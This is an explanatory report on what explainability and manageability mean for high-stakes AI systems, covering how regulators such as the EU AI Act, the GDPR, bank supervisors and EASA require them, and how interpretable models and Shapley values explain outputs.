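# Explainability and manageability as requirements for high-stakes AI systems: what the terms mean and how they are assessed

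## What explainability and manageability mean

People ask for explainability and manageability in high-stakes AI systems. A system is explainable if someone can tell a given person why it produced a particular output. It is manageable if the people responsible for it can see what it is doing, step in, and stop it.

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to decide on mortgage applications. The model turns down an applicant, and the bank's software sends the letter. The applicant wants to know why. A credit officer who thinks the refusal is a mistake wants to know whether anyone can overturn it, and whether the bank can switch the model off before it turns down several hundred more people. Answering one of them doesn't answer the other. The bank may be able to take the model offline within a minute and still have no idea why it refused this person. Or the staff may have the exact rule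 in writing, but the letters go out every night through a supplier's system that nobody at the bank can stop.

The pairing of the two ideas owes a good deal to DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. In its 2016 call for research proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the agency sought techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. According to DARPA, early AI programs reasoned by logical inference over symbols that people could more or less read, and they could produce a trace of their steps. The machine-learning systems that displaced them performed better but built their own internal representations, which are much harder to read. The users DARPA had in mind included an intelligence analyst who has to judge why an algorithm recommended some activity for further investigation,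 and a test operator who has to decide how to use a new autonomous system on future missions.

DARPA's scheme treats explanation as a means to several ends, one of which is management. The three research problems in the call (more explainable models, better explanation interfaces, and the psychology of explanation) are all about explaining. "Manage" there seems to mean mostly deciding when to rely on the system, where to send it, and perhaps how to correct its mistakes. Halting a system in the middle of an action is a different problem, and even an excellent explanation doesn't help if nobody has a way to stop the system. DARPA set aside 30 months of comparative evaluations to test whether explanations deliver the kind of management it wanted.

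### Explainability

In *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) found no commonly agreed definition of explainability and collected several competing ones. US bank regulators defined it in 2021 as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". A technical document that customers could not understand could meet that definition. The OECD's principles, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues paraphrase them, call for easy-to-understand information that lets the people affected by an outcome understand how the system arrived at it. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority asks how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. These bodies disagree about both what needs explaining and who has to understand it.

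Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish explainability from interpretability. They define explainability as being able to say why a model produced a given output, and interpretability as being able to say how it got there, which requires a human to understand the model's inner workings. In their view, a model that people can interpret is also explainable, but people can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without being able to follow its workings.

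The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assigns the same two questions to the opposite terms. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of its framework for managing AI risk, explainability covers how the system made a decision, and interpretability covers why it made the decision and what the output means to the user. If a bank is asked only for "explainability", compliance staff who follow NIST's definition will describe the mechanism, while those who follow the Institute's will give the reasons for the refusal. The US bank regulators' wording, which refers to inputs and outputs, is closer to NIST's. NIST is revising the framework, so its definitions may change.

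The international standards bodies ISO and IEC concede that the terminology is inconsistent. Their *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". The phrase "given human audience" is useful because it makes no sense to call a system explainable without saying to whom. Combining this definition with the Institute's "why" gives a workable convention. Explainability is the extent to which someone can give a particular person the reasons for a system's output or action, in a form that person can use. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can follow the inner workings of the model itself. Both come in degrees. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable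 may well end up with the answer "yes, to a certain extent".

The word "reasons" is also ambiguous. The March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC explainability specification distinguishes a rationale, which is the information on which the system based its decision, from a justification, which is information that would be enough to pick that decision, whether or not the system used it. The draft counts either one as an explanation if it is put into words that humans can understand. Suppose the mortgage model refused the applicant because of a postcode, but the letter cites a low income. If the income alone would have been enough for a refusal, the letter gives a justification, and the applicant can't tell that it isn't the rationale. Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for how well an explanation matches what the model computed.

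Concern about faithfulness is greatest for post hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model has produced its output. One common type, feature attribution, estimates how much each input contributed to the output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an example from insurance supervisors in which a driver is told that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Those percentages come from the explanation method, and finding out whether they accurately describe the model takes further work.

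People use post hoc methods because many models are "black boxes", a term that covers two different problems. The ISO/IEC draft calls a system a "closed box" if the people examining it can see only its outputs, and an "opaque box" if its structure is not intelligible in itself. A bank that licenses a simple scoring formula from a vendor who keeps it secret has a closed box, and a contract could give the bank access to the formula. A large neural network whose parameters anyone can download is open but still opaque, because people usually can't make sense of millions of numbers.

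### Manageability, controllability and oversight

Manageability is a less settled term than explainability. The trustworthiness section of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) has separate headings for controllability, explainability, predictability, transparency and several other properties, but none for manageability. The word works best as an umbrella term for several better-defined ideas. It describes the extent to which authorised people can observe a system's state, intervene in its operation and bring it to a safe state in time.

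The technical core is controllability. In ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification with the number TS 8200, it is the property that allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of an AI system. ISO and IEC set two conditions for achieving it:

- The system can represent its states to a controller, well enough for the controller to control it.
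- The system can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and doing so changes its state.

Explainability requires that operators have enough information about a system to know when to intervene. Manageability requires that they also have controls that let them do so, so neither monitoring nor controls are enough alone.

A *control point* is a part of the system's interface where a controller can apply a control. In a driverless car, this could be the brake pedal, the steering wheel, or the receiver for a remote stop command. A *transfer of control* is a change in who performs the control. One party releases a set of control points and another takes them over, which is distinct from using them. A driver who has taken hold of the wheel but not yet turned it has completed a transfer without controlling anything. A transfer from an autonomous system to a person is usually called a *takeover*.

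A *safe state* neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, and ISO and IEC count uncertain states as unsafe too. A stopped car may therefore be in a safe state on the hard shoulder but not in the fast lane of a motorway. An *out-of-control state* is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions. Possible causes include a broken communication link, limited resources and security problems. An empty car that has lost contact with its remote operator could therefore be out of control in this sense even while driving without error.

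In ISO/IEC TS 8200, the controller is an authorised human "or another external agent", so it need not be a person. A second computer that watches the first and cuts its power could satisfy both conditions. This is why ISO and IEC describe controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight and do not equate the two.

Oversight adds people. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as deliberate human activity intended to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Gaube and colleagues insist that this does not happen by accident, because an organisation has to assign particular people to the job, train them and give them a place in its structure. An organisation with a stop button has controllability,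 but it lacks oversight if nobody has the duty to watch over the button or the authority to press it.

The person's place in the process also matters. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human "in the loop" from a human "on the loop". With a human in the loop, the process yields no decision without that person's contribution. With a human on the loop, the process runs by default, and the person can prevent, change or override the result. To override is to replace a system's output or action with another. The two arrangements can look similar, but they differ when the person doesn't respond. If the human falls asleep, a computer that needs approval does nothing, while a computer that only gives the human a short time to veto goes ahead and acts.

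Baum and Laux dispute that gates are safer, at least when the person clicks "approve" on everything. Such a person is a necessary part of the process but provides no meaningful oversight. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this a realistic worry. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor consciously and to intervene to substantially reduce risk. One person can be both gate and overseer, but the two roles are in tension because that person has to check work they are helping to produce.

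*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) adds a form of controllability that emergency stops don't provide. In an intervention, a person changes what the system does for a while, or for one case, and then the system resumes. The main example is a car that parks itself. A driver who sees a group of small children coming can pause the manoeuvre until they have passed. If the car is about to roll over the unprotected ground around a tree, the driver can take the wheel for a moment, or tell the car to change direction earlier this once. If a system's only control is an off switch, its operator has to either tolerate a small error or lose the whole service, and will presumably tolerate many errors as a result.

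Bankers also use the word in another sense, which causes confusion. When a bank speaks of "managing" a model or having "controls" on it, it often means model risk management, the practices by which a bank or insurer validates, monitors and limits the models it uses. These practices control the organisation's conduct, and ISO and IEC explicitly separate this risk-management sense of the word from their own. The two senses are connected in practice, because the effectiveness of a limit on a model depends on someone's ability to enforce it.

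### How much a controller needs to know

ISO and IEC's first condition requires the system to show its state, which can consist of internal parameters or observable characteristics, but not to give reasons. A credit officer who sees the share of refusals double overnight knows enough to suspend the mortgage model, and can look for the cause afterwards. Because control does not depend on full explanation, ISO/IEC can say that controllability may matter for AI systems whose techniques "cannot provide full explainability".

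Herrmann rejects the argument that a driver does not need to know a car's parking algorithm because the driver can take over before the car hits a tree. In Herrmann's view, the driver should know whether a camera is dirty, the sensors were not built to detect the terrain, or the software is misreading good data. Gaube and colleagues likewise hold that the capacity to intervene requires both the understanding to recognise when action is needed and the control to carry it out.

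These objections seem right, but their scope is narrower than it first appears. The driver can avoid hitting the tree without a diagnosis. The diagnosis matters for deciding afterwards whether to clean the camera, avoid this street or stop using the feature. Recognising that something has gone wrong often requires understanding the task (what a good parking manoeuvre looks like) rather than the model. The objections are strongest where a wrong output looks just like a right one, because a person who can see only the output cannot tell them apart.

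So explainability and manageability can vary separately, and all four combinations are possible.

| | People can intervene in time | People cannot intervene in time |
|---|---|---|
| **People can follow the reasons** | A short decision tree that proposes loan refusals, with a credit officer who reviews each one before the letter goes out | A one-line trading rule that places its orders within microseconds |
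| **People cannot follow the reasons** | A neural network that flags possible bleeding on head scans, with a radiologist who is free to disregard it | A neural network that picks out suspected benefit fraud and triggers the penalties by itself |

If the model is a small decision tree, the credit officer can trace the refusal through a few if-then steps and reverse it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can take in only about seven rules or nodes, so a tree with several hundred branches belongs in the lower row even though all its rules are visible.

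A trading system might follow the rule "sell everything if the price falls two per cent within a minute". Anyone can read this rule, but the system sells before a trader can intervene, and switching it off prevents only later sales. Baum and Laux give a similar example of a car's emergency braking, which happens too fast for a person to correct. People can instead act beforehand, by adjusting how sensitive the brakes are or the distance at which they trigger. The trading firm could likewise cap the size of its orders. Explanation matters more than usual in these cases, because whoever sets a limit in advance has to predict what the system will do.

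The scan reader comes from Gaube and colleagues, who describe a tool that highlights suspect regions on CT scans of the head and gives a probability of haemorrhage. The radiologist may have no idea why the network scored a region so highly, but can look at the scan and disagree. Disregarding a false alarm is easy, but a bleed that the tool missed has no flag, so the radiologist has control only if radiologists also read the scans that the tool didn't flag. If the hospital lets the tool sort patients on its own, the same network moves to the right-hand column even though its parameters haven't changed, because manageability depends on the model, people and procedure together.

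For the last cell, Herrmann mentions AI-assisted systems for identifying social fraud whose consequences reach people automatically, with no human decision-maker yet able to intervene. If the model is a neural network, nobody can readily follow how it reaches its results either. The obstacle to intervention is that the organisation built no control point, or gave nobody the authority to use it. Speed is probably not the obstacle, since an agency could hold a benefit cut for a week while someone looks at the file, so the problem should be much easier to fix than a limit on human reaction time.

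### Operators, regulators and affected people

Since explainability is always explainability to someone, it helps to keep three audiences apart. The mortgage refusal has all of them.

The operator is the person who supervises or works with the system while it runs, in this case the credit officer. Operators need a reason they can take in quickly and that bears on the decision in front of them, which here is whether to override the refusal. An explanation that takes a minute to read would be too slow to help the supervisor of a driverless car. DARPA called operators end users, and they are usually the only ones of the three who can use a control point.

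A regulator cares less about any one applicant than about how the model treats all of them, including whether it underprices risk or discriminates unlawfully. This requires what Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call global explainability, an account of how the model works overall, whereas a local explanation covers a single output. Regulators can also wait longer for an explanation and read more technical material. They manage the system indirectly by acting on the bank, for example by restricting what it may use a complex model for.

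The affected person wants a local explanation in plain words, preferably including what to do next. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an example in which a lender tells an applicant that they were refused because their income was £30,000, and that an income of £45,000 would have led to an offer. The applicant would not have found this on the credit officer's screen or in the regulator's validation file. Affected people have no control points. They can only ask someone who has one to look again, and whether they are entitled to an answer depends on the law.

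The ISO/IEC explainability specification sets separate objectives for AI users, AI subjects (the people affected), regulators, developers, auditors and others. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that most existing supervisory requirements do not differentiate between audiences, so a bank has to work out for itself whom its explanation must satisfy.

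## What laws and supervisors require

When a European bank uses an algorithm to reject mortgage applicants, the EU's AI Act governs how companies design and supervise the system, data protection law governs what the bank owes the applicants, and banking supervisors have their own expectations about models. For the people who run the system, these rules tend to be firmer about the power to intervene than about explanation. Data protection law imposes the strictest duty to explain, which the bank owes to the applicant.

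### What the EU AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first group consists of systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, the administration of justice and the assessment of creditworthiness. The second is broadly AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts and medical devices. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If the bank licenses its mortgage model from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

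Article 13 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers what the provider must tell the deployer. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and it must come with instructions. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known circumstances that could make it less accurate or create risks. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

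That qualifier could matter a lot. If the software company sells a credit model with no explanation tool, it seems to have nothing to describe under that item. It still has to make the output interpretable, but the bank can interpret an output without knowing the reasons for it. If the instructions show how often past applicants with each score defaulted, the credit officer knows what a score of 620 means but not why this applicant got it. A strict regulator might insist on reasons anyway. Nobody has had to comply with Article 13 yet, so this is a guess.

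Article 14, on human oversight, is more concrete. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, for example with whatever interpretation tools are available
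- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

An inspector could ask to see the override and the stop working. The requirements about understanding are looser. An overseer has to know what the system does well and badly, but can know this without knowing why it produced a given output. All five requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 sets no response time, so a provider has to work out how fast a stop needs to be from the risks and the system's level of autonomy.

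A person "on the loop", who monitors the system and can only veto its outputs, seems to satisfy most of Article 14 of the EU AI Act. However, for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, even though these are some of the areas where a false match would do the most harm.

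Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads Article 14 as requiring that a human overseer be capable of oversight, not just present. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, cites the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, under which adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't overturn the output. Bauer argues that a regulator can see whether the deployer assigned and trained someone but not whether that person would catch an error. That is true if the regulator checks only paperwork. A regulator could learn more by having the deployer slip known errors into the queue and count how many the overseers stop, though Article 14 doesn't explicitly require such a test.

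Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. A bank would presumably fail the authority requirement if it left its stop button to a junior clerk who needed three signatures to press it. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them.

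Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, and to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. For example, a credit officer who sees refusals double overnight can't wait for the data scientists to explain the increase if it already suggests a risk to applicants' rights.

Banks satisfy the monitoring duty in Article 26 if they comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, so in practice their financial supervisors will largely determine what they monitor.

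### When the duties start

Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Legislators said they delayed the articles because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They fast-tracked the change so that it would take effect before the original deadline, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The change took effect six days before that deadline.

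Many systems already in use will have longer to comply. The Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One unit is enough to qualify the whole model, so a vendor that lawfully sells a single copy of a credit model in November 2027 can go on selling the same design to other banks without meeting the new requirements, possibly indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the benefit-fraud system that triggers penalties by itself, would have to comply by 2 August 2030.

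This exemption gives vendors a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even when a redesign would make it easier to explain or stop. The strength of that incentive will depend on what regulators count as a significant change. A frequently retrained model may lose the exemption quickly, or may keep it if retraining leaves the design unchanged.

The European Union also loosened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee AI systems to be competent. For some Annex I products, the Commission can limit how Articles 13 and 14 apply where product law already protects people at least as well, and it must specify those cases by August 2027. Machinery has moved out of the Act's main regime altogether, and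 the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

### Explanations for the people affected

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a mortgage applicant can already demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" if an organisation makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to give someone a contract. A lender and a scoring agency therefore can't avoid the rule by splitting the work between them.

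Case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, concerned what makes the information "meaningful". *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the ruling from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a dispute over a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator refused the customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the assessment properly, and the customer went back to court to have that finding enforced.

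The judgment, reproduced by the online law library BAILII, shows that Dun & Bradstreet's account was of little use to her because it was vague and appeared to be wrong. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good, although its profiling had led to her being treated as unable to afford €10 a month.

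The Vienna court appointed an expert, who wanted the company to disclose much more: the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to the customer for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. From the ranges, she could tell, for example, whether being 34 instead of 36 put her in a different age band. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could check whether the company had told her the truth.

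The Court of Justice held that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, for example that a higher income would have led to an offer. Giving the person an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible to them.

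The words "actually applied" seem to rule out, in these cases, a letter that cites low income when the model based its decision on postcode. The ruling therefore makes faithfulness a legal matter. A bank that uses a short decision tree can read the procedure off the model, but one that uses a neural network will probably need a post hoc method, and if that method misdescribes the model, the letter will too.

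The applicant can't easily detect this. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. In hard cases, an official or a judge may therefore have to compare the explanation with the model, and the right protects the applicant less if they lack the skills to make that comparison.

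Where the GDPR permits a fully automated decision because of a contract or the applicant's consent, Article 22 also lets the applicant express a view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. White & Case reported that amendments to the GDPR were under negotiation in August 2026, so these rights may change.

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a second right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, which, the law firm Steptoe notes, includes road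 traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

Article 86 is broader than the GDPR right in one respect, because it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. If a credit officer genuinely reviews each refusal, the bank may fall outside the GDPR provision but still owe an explanation under Article 86. That explanation is less detailed, though. It covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which could fit into two sentences with no account of how the model used the applicant's data. The right also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. A commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that it may have limited practical effect because the GDPR overshadows it. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026), which campaigned for Article 86, wants it to give consumers enough information to challenge a decision effectively.

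It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 today. The postponement doesn't cover it, and the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and legislators postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The exemption for older systems also exempts them from nearly the whole Act, not just the postponed sections. Read literally, the Act gives an applicant no claim under Article 86 if they were refused this month in a decision based on an existing model, though a court might read it more generously.

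### Banks and insurers

Financial supervisors worry instead that a bank will rely on a model that nobody there understands. When the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, first considered letting banks use their own models to calculate capital, it objected to any "black box" that bank staff did not understand well. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that many national guidelines on model risk management still don't mention explainability, but they imply it. Under these guidelines, directors should understand models well enough to challenge them, developers should document the theory and assumptions, and independent validators should judge whether the design is sound.

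A deep neural network makes all of that difficult. The guidelines are stricter for riskier models, and complexity counts towards risk, so explanations get the most scrutiny for the models that are hardest to explain. Models bought from suppliers add to the difficulty. Under the United Arab Emirates' standards, a bank that doesn't fully understand a supplier's model must treat it as unfit for purpose. Japan's principles acknowledge that validators may have to work with the best information available.

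In September 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues proposed that supervisors set the required level of explainability according to how a model is used, with the highest standards for decisions that a bank must explain to outsiders or where errors have serious consequences. Developers who choose a complex model would have to justify it by showing how much better it performs than simpler models across a range of substantially different inputs. The proposal reflects their own views, not those of the Bank for International Settlements.

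The more radical part is a waiver. A bank could use a model that falls short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The shortfall would have to be limited, and supervisors would take into account how risky the use is. The bank would also need safeguards:

- frequent tests, some by third parties, of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results
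- continuous monitoring of its outputs
- stronger risk management, data governance and human oversight
- circuit breakers, which halt the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions
- for high-impact uses, readiness to stop using the model rapidly once a relevant flaw appears

Nearly all of these are forms of manageability. In effect, the proposal lets a bank make up for missing explainability with extra control, which is reasonable for some of the purposes explanations serve. For example, if the concern is that a pricing model will lose money in unusual market conditions, monitoring the model and being able to stop it quickly will limit the loss whether or not anyone understands the model.

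The trade works less well for discrimination. A model that consistently underrates applicants from one district can give stable results, pass repeatability tests and never trip a circuit breaker. The bank would have to compare outcomes between groups to notice, and these safeguards don't do that unless the monitoring is designed for it. A stop button also doesn't help an applicant find out why the bank refused them. A European bank with a waiver from its supervisor would still have to give that applicant an explanation under the GDPR, which has no exception for models that perform well. The proposal also sets no threshold for a "limited" shortfall or a "significantly" better result, so much would depend on how supervisors applied it.

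Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest tighter limits on models that calculate regulatory capital, the money a bank must hold against losses. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or apply a stricter *output floor*. If the standard formula requires €100 million of capital and the floor is 80%, the bank must hold at least €80 million, even if its own model produces a figure of €50 million. A floor limits the damage when a model underestimates risk, without requiring anyone to explain the error.

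Insurance supervisors have already moved some way in this direction. In 2025 guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors said insurers should meaningfully explain the outcomes of their AI systems, especially where these affect consumers or solvency. Insurers could use complex models only to check and fine-tune traditional ones. If a highly complex system can't be made as explainable as desired, insurers should consider adding guardrails and human oversight. A system that can't be relied on in new conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person. The guidance also suggests choosing a simpler model where the risks are high or the explanation tools have limitations, a preference the waiver would relax.

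US bank regulators have gone further, with fewer conditions. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced guidance from 2011 and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the guidance, validators should examine whether a model is conceptually sound, but the regulators accept that for some models, "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them.

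Benchmarking is an alternative to explanation. A bank could run its neural network and a simple scorecard on the same applications and look into the cases where they disagree, although the comparison doesn't show why the network reached a different result. Unlike the waiver, the US guidance doesn't require a bank to prove that the complex model is better before relying on such a comparison.

The Federal Reserve's guidance also describes how banks can control a model. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. If a model's performance deteriorates, the bank can redevelop it or apply an overlay, which is an adjustment to the model's output. Independent experts should challenge models and have enough standing in the bank to get them changed. The guidance describes good practice but sets no enforceable standards,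 and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy. The regulators called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to choose their own controls. The guidance also excludes simple deterministic rules. Under these exclusions, a chatbot that drafts credit assessments does not count as a model, and neither does the one-line trading rule.

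The OCC, which supervises national banks, withdrew the 2011 guidance and a handbook for bank examiners in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The handbook was one of US supervisors' most explicit texts on explainability, and it had required a judgment on whether a hard-to-evaluate model's explainability suited its use. The OCC said in April that it and the other regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

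Canada's federal supervisor of financial institutions, OSFI, has chosen a wider scope than the US guidance. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025) takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers banks, insurers, and trust and loan companies. The law firm DWW points out that the previous version covered only models that generate quantitative estimates, while the new one covers any model that "processes input data to generate results". On its face, this includes the chatbot that the US guidance leaves out.

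Institutions had asked OSFI for more guidance on explainability, so it added some for every stage of a model's life. In its 2023 draft, OSFI already expected validators to make sure that the relevant stakeholders could understand a model. Its expectations are proportional to risk, so a bank can do less for a model that sorts internal mail than for one that refuses mortgages.

### Aviation and defence

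The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two audiences for explanations that banking guidelines often treat as one. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who can study a system at length. Operational explainability is for pilots and air traffic controllers, who need relevant information at the right time and level of detail.

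The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to aviation indirectly. In 2026 the European Union amended its main aviation regulation so that the Commission must take those requirements, including Articles 13 and 14 on transparency and oversight, into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. Legislators wanted to leave aviation's existing certification and enforcement arrangements intact. Aircraft manufacturers will therefore follow the aviation rules' version of the transparency and oversight requirements.

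The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The US Defense Department adopted its own AI principles in 2020, and two of them correspond closely to explainability and manageability. "Traceable" means that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that others can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. "Governable" means that the system is designed to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate it if it shows unintended behaviour. Neither principle requires the department to explain a system to anyone outside it, including the people targeted by a weapon or surveillance system.

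### The regimes compared

| Regime | Explanation owed to whom | Intervention required | What may substitute for explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The deployer, as information for interpreting outputs | Overseers can override outputs and stop the system; deployers must suspend it if it may present a risk | Possibly documented accuracy and limitations, if the system has no explanation tool |
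| EU AI Act, Article 86 (usable date unclear) | The affected person | None | Nothing, but the right gives way to equivalent rights in other EU law |
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 (in force) | The affected person | Human intervention on request, for some automated decisions | Nothing; an authority or court decides on access to trade secrets |
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' proposal (not a rule) | Supervisors, customers and others, depending on the use | Circuit breakers and readiness to stop | Clearly better performance, with testing, monitoring and oversight |
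| US SR 26-2 (non-binding) | The bank's own validators and users | None; limits on use and overlays are suggested practice | Benchmarking against other models |
| Canada's E-23 (from May 2027) | Relevant stakeholders, in the 2023 draft | Risk controls in proportion to the model's risk | Lighter expectations for low-risk models |
| EASA guidance | Engineers, certifiers and investigators; separately, pilots and controllers | Depends on the level of automation | No general substitute |
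| US defence principles | Relevant personnel | Ability to disengage or deactivate the system | No stated substitute |

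## How a system's behaviour is explained

How a bank explains a refusal depends first on whether people can read its model.

### Models that people can read directly

A decision tree sorts applicants with a series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether their debts exceed 40% of their income. Those who answer yes go down one branch, where the next question might be whether they missed a payment in the past two years. Each path ends in a decision or a probability. The training software picks the questions by trying many splits of the bank's past loans and keeping the ones that best separate borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted.

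A small decision tree can be explained to both an applicant and a regulator. The applicant gets the path their case took through the tree, such as "We refused you because your debts exceed 40% of your income and you missed a payment." The regulator gets the whole tree. Both explanations are exact because they come straight from the model.

A scorecard is a table of points. Suppose everyone starts with 500, and an applicant gets 35 points for an income of £30,000, 10 for debts of £24,000 and 45 for ten years with the same bank. The total is 590, and the bank requires 620 for a loan. The credit officer can see that the applicant is 30 points short and would have qualified with debts below £10,000, which earn 55 points instead of 10.

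Generalised additive models use the same idea but replace the points with curves. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list them alongside decision trees as models that are interpretable by nature. The formula is

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_p$ are the inputs, $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the predicted average outcome, $\beta_0$ is a starting value, and each $f$ is a curve that the software learns from data. The function $g$ puts the prediction on a scale where the contributions can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, $g$ is usually the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. If the starting value is 1.0, income contributes −0.4, and debt contributes −1.7, then the total is −1.1, which converts to a probability of about 0.25.

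Validators can plot each curve and investigate anything odd, such as an unexplained dip in the income curve at £50,000, before the bank uses the model. The bank can also easily turn the largest negative contribution into a sentence for the applicant, who has no use for log-odds.

The basic model is simple because each input has the same effect on the log-odds whatever the other inputs are, so it can't represent debt being much worse for people on low incomes. Developers can add a term such as $f_{12}(x_1, x_2)$ for a pair of inputs and plot it as a heat map. However, 20 inputs make 190 pairs, and a model with many of these terms is hard to read.

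### Shapley values

A neural network has no such curves to plot, but one alternative is to run it many times and work out how much each input contributed to a given output. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. SHAP, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues trace to a 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee, applies this idea by treating a model's inputs as the participants and its output as the proceeds.

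Suppose a mortgage model uses only income and debt to calculate an applicant's probability of approval. With neither input known, the probability is 0.60, the average across applicants. For one applicant, it is 0.50 if we know only their income, 0.30 if we know only their debt, and 0.10 if we know both. The two inputs together therefore lower the probability by 0.50, and explaining the output means deciding how much of that drop to attribute to each.

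The answer depends on which input we reveal first, so Shapley's method averages over the possible orders:

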